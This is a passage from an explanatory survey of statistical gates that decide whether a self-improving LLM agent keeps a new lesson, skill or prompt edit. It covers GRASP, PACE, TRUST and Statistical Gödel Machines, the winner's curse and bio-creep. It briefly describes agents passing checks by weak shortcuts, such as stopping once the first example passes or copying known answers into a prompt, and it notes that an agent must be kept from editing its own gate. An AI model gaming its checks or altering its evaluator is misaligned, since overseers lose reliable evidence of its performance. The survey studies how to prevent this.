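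The full method completed 78.8% of AppWorld tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 68.2% for the best rival method using the same model. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it scored 39.2% with GPT-4o, compared with 36.7% for the best rival using that model. The next table shows the AppWorld results when the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, and how many of the accepted lessons did harm on separate tasks.

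| Version | AppWorld tasks completed | Accepted lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Free-form lessons, with no stated conditions | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| No tests designed to prove the lesson wrong | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No tests on tasks already solved | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of lessons | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| A language model's opinion in place of test results | 74.1% | 9.4% |

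Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion more than doubled the share of harmful lessons, so the source of feedback matters for stored lessons as it does for single answers. Without narrowing, the share of harmful lessons rose only slightly, but the agent completed fewer tasks because it had to throw away lessons it could have repaired. A more conservative gate also did little harm, but its gains were much smaller.

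Even so, 16 lookalikes are too few to rule out a moderate problem. With a 5% limit, none of the 16 may fail, but a lesson that fails on 10% of all lookalikes would still pass nearly one time in five (0.9^16 = 0.185). It would take 59 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for sampling error, but their experiments used a gate based on the raw rates. With only eight tests per lesson, targeted tests found about twice as many harmful lessons as random ones.

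### Skills that mustn't undo earlier successes

Tang and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its system keeps a small library of skills, each with a trigger, a rule and an example. After every 48 training tasks, the system groups the failures by cause, and a language model proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill.

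The system tests each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had solved. It also reruns the current library, because some results will change by chance. If F is the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves and R the number of previously solved tasks that it now fails, the gate accepts an edit only if

(F(new) − F(current)) − (R(new) − R(current)) > 0 and R(new) ≤ R(current).

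Suppose that on the rerun, the current library solves 3 of the 18 failed tasks and fails 2 of the 18 solved ones. The gate accepts an edit that solves 7 and fails 2. It rejects an edit that solves 9 and fails 3, even though the net gain over the current library is larger (5 tasks instead of 4), because that edit fails one more of the solved tasks than the current library does.

Moll and colleagues compared GRASP with five methods that store notes, rules or skills without such a check. The simplest adds a correction note after every failure. In the main benchmark, MedAgentBench, agents look up patient records and enter orders on a test server. It measures whether they follow procedures correctly, not whether patients would benefit. The table shows accuracy on separate test tasks.

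| Model | No stored lessons | A note after every failure | Best of the five methods | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% | 41.2% | 67.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% | 35.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | 45.3% | 47.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (low reasoning effort) | 45.1% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 85.4% |

A stronger model didn't make unchecked lessons reliable. With GPT-5.4, the five methods scored between 43.8% and 47.4%, about the same as with no lessons. The model did write useful lessons with GRASP, but the other methods had no way to separate useful lessons from the rest.

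Experiments that remove parts of GRASP support the same conclusion. When gpt-oss-120b wrote one edit at a time and the system accepted all of them, accuracy was 40.1%, no better than with an empty library. With four edits per round and no gate, it reached 63.5%. When the system ran all the tests but ignored the results in choosing an edit, accuracy was 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on how it chose, so GRASP's advantage doesn't come simply from using more compute.

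Moll and colleagues then gave the same gate to the five rival methods. Each improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on the test tasks, but none improved on types of task absent from training. When the rivals could also choose among four candidates, the best reached 62.2%. Moll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to GRASP's library, which is small and lets the model change or remove old skills. It held about five skills on average and added between a sixth and a ninth as much text to the prompt as the memory and skill-library methods did. But a version of GRASP that could only add skills still scored 80.2%, so editing old ones can't account for most of the gap. The grouping of failures and the format of the skills may also have contributed.

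The check protects only the kinds of task it includes. On a second version of the benchmark, GRASP lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on new types of task from 83.6% to 67.0%, though results varied widely between runs. GRASP made no difference for GPT-4.1 on the familiar types. On those tasks, GPT-4.1 most often failed because it ran out of its eight permitted actions while searching through pages of records, and no method taught it to avoid this.

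GRASP also worked better where tasks followed a recurring pattern. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 20.7% to 41.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop where Reflexion had brought no clear improvement. On open-ended operating-system tasks, the score went from 48.6% to 49.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

This testing can add 180 runs to each round of 48 training tasks, 36 for the current library and 36 for each of four edits. An agent also needs tasks it can safely repeat, which it may not have in everyday use.

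### Agents that meet each task once

*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, the Carnegie Mellon thesis mentioned earlier, studies agents that can't repeat tasks. It starts from Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method in which an agent builds up a playbook of advice as it works, and tests whether the part that writes the playbook can itself learn from experience. In two variants, that part has its own lasting memory, and in one of them it first practised on repeated tasks.

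Neither variant reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style system on AppWorld. In an experiment with a smaller model, the added memory produced a much longer playbook and worse results. That fits the evidence from GRASP that accumulating advice can worsen performance, although the thesis doesn't establish that length was the cause.

AppWorld should suit this kind of learning because its tasks are related and reuse the same interfaces. The thesis therefore also reports results for ACE on Toolathlon, which covers 32 software applications and 604 tools (*The Tool Decathlon*). There, agents with a playbook did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing. Negative results like these are useful because researchers typically report such methods as wins on a single benchmark, as Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*.

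The thesis looked for an explanation by using an automated procedure to audit 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 reports identified problems with the benchmark, and only 35 also found well-supported mistakes by the agent. In the other 39, an agent that treated the failed score as proof of its own mistake would have had no good basis for a lesson. These tasks were chosen because agents often failed them, so the figures don't show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole.

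*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that found similar faults in other benchmarks: hidden dependencies on the test environment, gaps in instructions and graders with limited logic. In everyday use, a task can also fail because a website is down or a request is ambiguous, and a rule the agent stores in response may make its later work worse.

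### What one attempt can establish

How much an agent can learn from one attempt depends on how surprising the result would be if the lesson were wrong. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and there is a 50% chance that writing a plan first raises this to 80%. If it writes a plan and succeeds, the probability that planning helps rises only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, because the agent would probably have succeeded anyway. Even if planning does help, the agent would need about 30 attempts on average to become 95% sure.

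Suppose a booking tool rejects "5 March 2027" with an instruction to put the year first, then accepts "2027-03-05". If there were an even chance beforehand that the tool required this format, and only a 1% chance of seeing these results if it didn't, the probability rises to 99%. One attempt is enough because the agent can check the fact directly rather than infer it from whether a whole task succeeded.

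The evidence supports different requirements for different kinds of lesson.

| Lesson | Reasonable evidence before storing it |
|---|---|
| This tool accepts dates only with the year first | One rejected call and one corrected call |
| For return flights, fill in both dates | Tests on similar bookings, lookalikes and tasks already solved |
| Write a plan before every task | Repeated comparisons with and without a plan |
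| Never use this tool | Repeated failures with a known cause, and occasional retests afterwards |

Agents need to retest rules that forbid something, because following such a rule stops them from gathering evidence against it. The earlier rule to hand back database bugs is one example. An agent that can't run the necessary tests can still log its observations without acting on them, and turn one into a lesson when later tasks support it.

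Even a well-checked fact about an interface holds only for that interface. When Moll and colleagues moved skill libraries to a benchmark with a different way of calling tools, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 51.5% to between 45.7% and 48.3%. The agent should store the tool's name and version with each fact, and recheck the fact when either changes.

Lessons also need monitoring after the agent stores them. Tang and colleagues keep a running score of how often each lesson fails to have its expected effect, and stop using the lesson once its score passes a limit. When they switched this monitoring off, the share of uses in which a lesson failed this way rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

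## Deciding on one change: keeping what scored higher, or testing it

Most self-improvement loops score the current version and the candidate on the development set and keep the candidate if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule near-universal and argues that it is the weak point of such loops, because a candidate often scores higher by chance alone.

### How often a worthless change gets through

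Suppose the development set has 40 tasks, and the incumbent and the candidate each have a 0.6 probability of solving any task, independently. The candidate is no better than the incumbent, yet it scores strictly higher about 45% of the time. When it does, it leads by almost four tasks on average, so the log shows an improvement of nearly 10 percentage points. If the proposer writes four such candidates and the gate picks the one with the highest score, that candidate scores higher than the incumbent about 76% of the time.

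Two versions of a real agent usually succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, which makes chance differences in their scores smaller but doesn't eliminate them. If the candidate and the current version are equally good and get different results on only six tasks, the candidate still scores higher 34% of the time.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a harmful edit that got through in this way. The agent wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. The proposer's edit instructed it to finish once its program appeared to pass the first example in the problem statement. The score rose on four of 40 development problems and fell on two, so the gate accepted the edit. On 300 held-out problems, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75.07% to 67.00%. One held-out problem was to find the greatest possible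 number of days off in a Martian year. The first example had exactly two full weeks, and the edited agent submitted a program that ignored leftover days.

### The winner's curse

When a loop picks the highest of several noisy scores, it tends to pick one that luck has raised. The chosen candidate's score therefore overstates its worth on average, even if each score on its own is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size for the best of K candidates on fresh tasks, assuming normal distributions:

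overstatement = κ·e²/√(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e is that of each candidate's own measurement error, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16).

In the 40-task example, e is about 7.7 points. If s is 3 points, the highest-scoring of four candidates looks about 7.4 points better than it is, and only 13% of its lead over the average candidate is real. With 640 tasks, the overstatement falls to about 1.1 points. Requiring the winner to beat the incumbent increases the overstatement when most candidates are harmful, because a harmful candidate can pass only if its score is too high by chance.

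Hu and Tang measured the effect in a preregistered study. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, usually with four rewrites per round, and the researchers compared the final development scores with accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. The development scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 development tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In one setting, where the model sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the development score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

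GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, also overstated its gains with newer models. Starting from good prompts and using 16 validation tasks, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both the bank messages and a test of sorting questions into 50 types. The real gains were 4.1 and 1.6 points. A loop can remove this bias from its reports by scoring the first and current versions on held-out tasks. With 64 such tasks, Hu and Tang's estimates were right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points.

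Reusing the same tasks also affects later decisions, because a lucky incumbent keeps its inflated score and new candidates have to beat it. By the second half of the registered runs with 16 tasks, the incumbent's development score had risen 13.6 points more than its held-out accuracy. The inflated score could shut out real improvements, but it also blocks harmful edits. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements in most of the settings Hu and Tang examined. In a small comparison with three runs per method, drawing new development tasks each round doubled the number of commits but reduced the held-out gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points, so fresh tasks alone don't make the keep-if-higher gate safe.

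### Asking one dataset many questions

Reusing a development set is adaptive data analysis, in which each analysis of a dataset depends on the results of earlier ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 meaningless features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. This classifier scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

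The proposed remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the averages on the training and holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided the two averages rarely differ by more than the threshold.

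An open-ended loop will keep producing edits that fit its training tasks too closely, so it will eventually use up the budget and need new tasks. The guarantee also requires far more data than agent developers have. For 100 questions, errors below 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the constants in the theorem imply about 5.5 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and Thresholdout prevented overfitting in their simulation with looser settings. That simulation still used 10,000 holdout examples, 250 times as many as the 40 tasks in the earlier example.

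A second method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no, which is all a gate needs. Its upper bound on the chance of a false yes is the chance for a candidate fixed in advance, multiplied by the number of possible histories of earlier answers. With 100 candidates and at most three yeses, that number is up to 166,751. Keeping the chance of a false yes for the hundredth candidate below 5% would require a lead of about five standard deviations. In the 40-task example, that is 22 tasks, but a candidate can lead an incumbent that solves 24 by at most 16. With 4,000 tasks, the required lead would be about 5.5 percentage points.

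*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams gradually overfit the leaderboard by resubmitting entries. Its method changes a team's displayed score only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin, so small lucky rises give the team no feedback. The method aims to estimate only the best score so far accurately, which is easier than estimating every entry's score.

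A loop could easily add such a margin to its gate, but it would then reject every real improvement smaller than the margin. The Ladder's guarantee also requires a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many examples. For one account and an error of 5 points, M/ε³ is 8,000.

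Both methods also assume that the analyst or team sees only scores or answers. But in many agent loops, the proposer reads full traces from the development tasks, which reveal much more.

### Betting on the candidate

PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) is a gate that commits a change only when evidence supports it. It runs the incumbent and candidate versions on the same tasks, one at a time, and counts only discordant pairs, the tasks that exactly one version solves. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent should solve at most half of these.

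The gate treats each discordant pair as a bet on the candidate. Its wealth, E, starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

E ← E(1 + λ(2w − 1)),

where w is 1 if the candidate solved the task and 0 if the incumbent did, and λ is the fraction of wealth it stakes. With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate commits as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

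E is an e-process, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the gate checks it. An ordinary 5% significance test lacks this property, because checking it after every task and stopping at the first favourable result gives luck many chances. The proof for PACE is short. If the candidate wins each pair with probability p, E changes on average by a factor of

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1).

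For a candidate that is no better, p is at most ½, so this factor is at most 1. The expected wealth therefore never exceeds its starting value of 1, whatever rule the gate uses to stop. Suppose the gate stops when E reaches 20, and let P be the probability that this ever happens. The expected final wealth is then at least 20P, and since it cannot exceed 1, P is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, and it keeps the chance of committing to a candidate that is no better at or below α.

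The protection makes small improvements hard to detect. Eight straight wins are enough to commit, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but it takes about 1.7 wins to make up for one loss. A candidate that wins more than 50% of its discordant pairs is a real improvement, but the logarithm of E falls on average if it wins fewer than about 63%. In the 40-task example, a candidate has to solve about 72% of tasks to reach that break-even point, 12 percentage points more than the incumbent.

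The table compares the two gates' chances of committing in that example.

| Candidate's true success rate (incumbent: 60%) | Commit if the score is higher | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 45% | 2% |
| 70% | 80% | 11% |
| 80% | 97% | 39% |

PACE rejects nearly all bad candidates, but also most good ones. It does better when an edit fixes some tasks and breaks none, because eight fixes are then enough for acceptance. The harmful APPS edit, with four wins and two losses, would have ended with E at about 1.27 and been rejected. Smaller bets lower the break-even share of wins but slow the test. With λ = 0.2, that share is 55%, but the gate needs 17 straight wins to accept an edit.

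### Experiments with small models

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that solved school-level maths problems. A separate language model proposed one prompt edit per round. The gates used 40 development tasks, and ZayxShawn measured the results on another 120 tasks.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that deleting it would bring a large, known gain. PACE captured the gain with one commit per run. The keep-if-higher gate made three or more commits per run, and 30 to 42% of those commits brought no improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both gates gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the keep-if-higher gate 54, but the keep-if-higher gate's results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance. When a milder instruction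 left only 18 points to recover, the keep-if-higher gate recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

In the other experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run.

| Model size (parameters) | Commits per run, usual gate | Share with no improvement | Change in accuracy, usual gate | Commits per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
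| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

The usual gate thus made 13 to 21 commits per run, most of them false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, the middle model's loss varied too much between runs to be clear, and the largest had no net loss. False commits include edits that leave accuracy unchanged, so a high rate of them doesn't always mean the agent got worse.

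A paired test on a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring strong evidence rather than from betting. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it used 1,712 task evaluations, while the usual gate used 2,080.

The evidence is limited to three to five runs per setting, one family of small models, and prompt edits. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss of accuracy under the usual gate in early runs, but it did not recur in their registered study. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 worthless candidates could still make up to five false commits on average unless it sets an error budget for the whole run.

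### Tasks that have shaped the candidate

PACE's proof assumes that a worthless candidate wins at most half of the discordant pairs on the test tasks. That assumption can fail if the proposer has already seen results on those tasks. Suppose the incumbent fails 16 of 40 tasks, and the proposer copies the answers to eight of them into the prompt. If nothing else changes, the candidate wins eight pairs and loses none, so it passes with E at 25.6 despite being no better on new tasks. ZayxShawn claims the guarantee only for a fixed candidate and relies on experiments to measure the effect of reuse.

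A stress test by Gao and colleagues shows how large the problem can become, although it used the keep-if-higher gate. Their agent used the same 20 questions to write edits and to judge them. Its average score on those questions rose by 24.44 points, but by round 10 its score on 100 test questions was 2.15 points below the start. In one case, the agent stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. It then retrieved this memory for a new question about a different album, which changed how it chose its sources and removed a passage it needed.

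Reusing tasks can also make the test too strict. If the incumbent was chosen partly because it got lucky on these tasks, an equally good candidate will tend to win fewer than half of the pairs. Choosing the best of several candidates and then testing it on the same tasks makes the test too lenient. With four candidates, the maximum chance of a false commit can rise from 5% to 20%.

Gao and colleagues correct for reuse by raising the break-even point of the bet by ζβ, where ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier test and β is an allowance for how much better reuse may make a worthless candidate look. They cannot determine β from data. In their tests on questions that require several documents, the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement fell from 23% without the correction to 0% with β = 0.03, but the average gain fell from 11.0 to 7.1 points. A β of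 0.01 gave the highest average gain, 11.6 points.

A simpler precaution is to let the proposer read traces only from tasks that the gate never uses, as Hu and Tang did in their registered study. The gate's decisions still reveal a little about its tasks, but far less than the traces would.

### When the simple gate does as well

Fewer false commits don't necessarily produce a better agent. Hu and Tang compared gates on single decisions with fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the keep-if-higher gate lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while PACE raised it by 0.02 points because it almost never committed. With 128 tasks, the keep-if-higher gate gained 0.50 points per decision and PACE gained 0.43. In the registered study of whole runs, which did not include PACE, none of the stricter gates reliably beat the keep-if-higher gate. A fixed 5% paired test on 16 tasks gave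 up 7.4 and 12.3 points of the available gain in the two question-sorting settings.

Gao and colleagues tested PACE over whole runs of 30 rounds, with up to 40 tasks per decision, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on two question-answering benchmarks and APPS. The keep-if-higher gate finished ahead of PACE in four of the six settings, with an average gain of 23.6 points compared with 22.4. Between 35% and 65% of its commits brought no improvement, compared with at most 7% for PACE, but it accepted 38 to 60% of the real improvements, while PACE accepted 4 to 16%. It also had larger setbacks during runs, averaging 3 to 8 points from peak to trough, while PACE's were close to zero. The starting agents were deliberately given weaknesses, so these results may not apply to agents that are already good.

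How strict a gate should be depends on the candidates it receives. For a single decision with independent errors, Hu and Tang show that the best rule is to commit when the measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s²,

where μ is the candidates' average true effect, s is the spread of those effects, and e is here the standard error of the measured gain. If candidates are neutral on average, the threshold is zero and the keep-if-higher gate is optimal. If they lower success by 2 points on average, with a spread of 5, the threshold in the 40-task example is 9.6 points, or a lead of four tasks. With 640 tasks, it is 0.6 points.

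In practice, a loop has to estimate μ and s. When Hu and Tang estimated them from earlier runs, runs with the resulting gate ended about 2 points below those with the usual one with 16 tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant. The right values also change during a run. In the question-sorting runs, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt were improvements, but at most 20% of later ones were. A loop that starts from a crude prompt can therefore reasonably accept its first rewrite on much weaker evidence than it requires for later ones.

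## Limiting wrong changes over a whole run

A gate that accepts 5% of worthless candidates will eventually make a false commit. If a loop tests 20 worthless candidates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false commit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 candidates, the chance is 99.4%.

Even if a gate has at most a 5% chance of accepting each worthless candidate, far more than 5% of its commits can be false. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are worthless and 10 are real improvements, and the gate accepts 5% of the worthless ones and 20% of the improvements. On average it makes 4.5 false commits and 2 good ones, so about 69% of its commits are false.

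Statisticians use two error rates for a whole series of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false commit during the run. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false commits among all commits. The family-wise error rate is stricter because a run with 19 good commits and one false one counts as a failure, although only 5% of its commits were false.

### Small losses that add up

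Regulators of medical software faced this problem before agent developers did. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which never change after approval, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their products under a procedure agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) treats that procedure as a rule for accepting or rejecting each proposed change in an open-ended series.

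Diagnostic software is scored on at least two measures: sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A gate that required gains on both would block many useful updates. Feng and colleagues therefore accept an update if it improves at least one score and lowers no other by more than a set margin, which was 5 points in their simulations.

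Such a margin allows a slow decline even if every test result is correct. Suppose each update lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which score falls. Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but each pair lowers both scores by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both are 12.5 points lower. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. When Feng and colleagues simulated such updates, a gate that compared each candidate only with the latest approved version let both scores fall well below their starting values.

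Their remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far. In the example, the second update leaves both scores below the original's, so the comparison with the original blocks it. The gate runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. Since a candidate must pass every comparison, the extra tests don't raise its chance of passing by luck.

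Comparing candidates only with the original version isn't enough, because the software could lose everything it has gained since. That rule did worst in a second simulation, where the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better.

The gate of Feng and colleagues also has an error budget. It spends part of the budget on each test and recovers that part after a set number of rounds. If the limit covers the whole run, the gate never recovers anything, so later tests must get stricter until real improvements rarely pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the symbol α for a test's permitted error rate. Even a budget that refills can lower performance. In the second simulation, where many of the proposals were good, the gate most open to bio-creep had the best average performance. It compared candidates only with the latest version, and it did best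 because it tested each one at a looser level.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such testing procedures control the error rate only if the data come from one distribution throughout, which requires that the patient population stay the same. The assumption also fails for an agent whose users bring it different tasks over time.

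### A budget for any false commit

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a statistical test, and limits the probability of any false commit over the whole run to δ. Before test number k, the gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and sets aside a part α(k) of the error budget. It draws fresh test tasks only after these steps. It commits the candidate if the evidence, measured by an e-process as in PACE, reaches 1/α(k). A failed or interrupted test also uses up its part of the budget. The agent must not be able to edit the gate, its test data or its record of how much of the budget has been used.

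One suitable schedule is

α(k) = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the levels are added up, and the total never exceeds δ. The guarantee follows in one line:

P(any false commit) ≤ Σ P(false commit at test k) ≤ Σ α(k) ≤ δ.

The first step is the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. It holds even if the events are related, so candidates may depend on all earlier results. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it, so the gate needs fresh data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every commit is a real improvement. Bio-creep cannot occur in that case, because the gate tolerates no loss.

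The gate can get fresh data without new tasks by drawing at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool, as long as it freezes the candidate first. The guarantee then covers only the average score on that pool, which a proposer could still raise by memorising answers.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small problem where they could calculate every version's true success rate. The program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing them into slices, and each edit changed the number of slices. A screening step compared the two versions on eight randomly drawn curves. If the result was favourable, the stricter gates ran up to 1,024 further comparisons. The table gives results for 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, with δ at 5%.

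| Gate | Runs with a false commit | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 5% limit for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The whole-run budget removed the false commits and raised final success by less than 2 points, but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening. The ordinary 5% test did equally well with slightly fewer resources. When the researchers required more accurate areas, even screening made no false commits, and all three working gates reached the same final success rate. The experiment therefore supports more careful testing than screening, but gives no evidence that a whole-run budget is better than a limit on each test.

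Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in a run where the gate decided on two candidates. The first candidate beat its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and lost on 954, so the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher in development, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On separate images, the first candidate raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second would have added 0.04 points. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

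### How the budget runs out

With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the fortieth 0.003%. Wu and colleagues calculated how these falling levels affect a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons and loses 45%, when the gate can make at most 512 comparisons.

| Test | Chance that their gate accepts the candidate | Highest chance for any test at that level |
|---|---|---|
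| Fixed 5% level | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First in the run | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the fortieth attempt no test of this size could accept the candidate more than 4% of the time.

Small development sets reach this limit much sooner. In the earlier example, where the incumbent solves 24 of 40 tasks, a perfect candidate wins 16 discordant pairs and loses none. With PACE's usual bets, the candidate's evidence reaches 1.5¹⁶, or about 657. The fifth test requires 600 and the sixth 840, so even a perfect candidate would fail from the sixth test on.

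The effect on a whole run depends on how large the available improvements are. Wu and colleagues simulated runs in which 30% of candidates had no effect and the rest ranged from harmful to strongly beneficial. The table compares the two kinds of limit in two of their four settings, with performance in arbitrary units.

| Gain from the best candidates | Limit of 5% | Runs with a false commit | Good commits per run | Final performance |
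|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Each test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | Each test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The stricter budget reduced final performance by about 4% when strong improvements were available, and by about three quarters when the best candidates were only modestly better. The ordinary 5% gate made far fewer errors than the worst case allows, partly because its betting test is stricter in practice than its nominal level.

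Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a loop of this kind must eventually stop accepting changes. Suppose no set of test results is ever more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a worthless one. A test that accepts a worthless candidate with probability at most α(k) can then accept the actual one with probability at most C·α(k). Adding this up over an endless run gives

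expected number of commits ≤ C·δ,

which is finite even if the proposer never runs out of improvements. If each test makes at most N comparisons that end in a win or a loss, C is at most 2ᴺ. With N = 10 and δ = 5%, the loop can expect at most 51 commits in its lifetime. With N = 512 the bound has more than 150 digits, so the theorem gives no useful forecast of when commits will end.

A loop can avoid this result by making its later tests larger, and they don't have to grow quickly. According to a conservative formula in the same paper, a loop needs about 2,030 comparisons in the first test, 3,270 in the tenth and 4,540 in the hundredth to have an 80% chance of accepting a 10-point improvement. A run-level budget is therefore practical where test tasks are plentiful, but with 40 tasks it soon blocks nearly every change.

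### A budget for the share of bad commits

Gao and colleagues aim for the looser target. Their gate, TRUST, limits what they call the false evolution rate: the expected share of commits that lower the agent's success by at least a margin ε. The permitted error rate in each round is

α = c × (R + 1),

where R is the number of commits so far and c is the amount the round takes from the budget. The total of all these charges is at most q, the limit on the false evolution rate.

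The factor R + 1 is valid because a bad commit that follows R others makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the run's commits. If a limit of 30% is split equally over 30 rounds, c is 1 percentage point. The level is then 1% for the first test and 5% after four commits. Each commit makes later tests easier to pass, whereas in a Statistical Gödel Machine each test is harder than the one before.

TRUST also has a language model shift the budget towards candidates that look promising. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the gate fixes each level before the results are in. On one benchmark the final score was 44.9% with this help and 43.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

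The experiments are those described earlier, with 30 rounds and up to 40 tasks per decision. The table gives averages over all six combinations of benchmark and model. "Bad commits" here includes every change that brought no improvement on 300 test problems.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Bad share of commits | Share of improvements accepted | Largest drop during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
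| Keep if higher | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

TRUST nearly eliminated bad commits without lowering the final gain. Its 1.2-point lead over the keep-if-higher gate could be due to chance, and the simpler gate did better in two of the six settings. PACE limits errors only for each candidate, but its share of bad commits was even lower than TRUST's. Over 30 rounds, TRUST's practical advantage was accepting more improvements.

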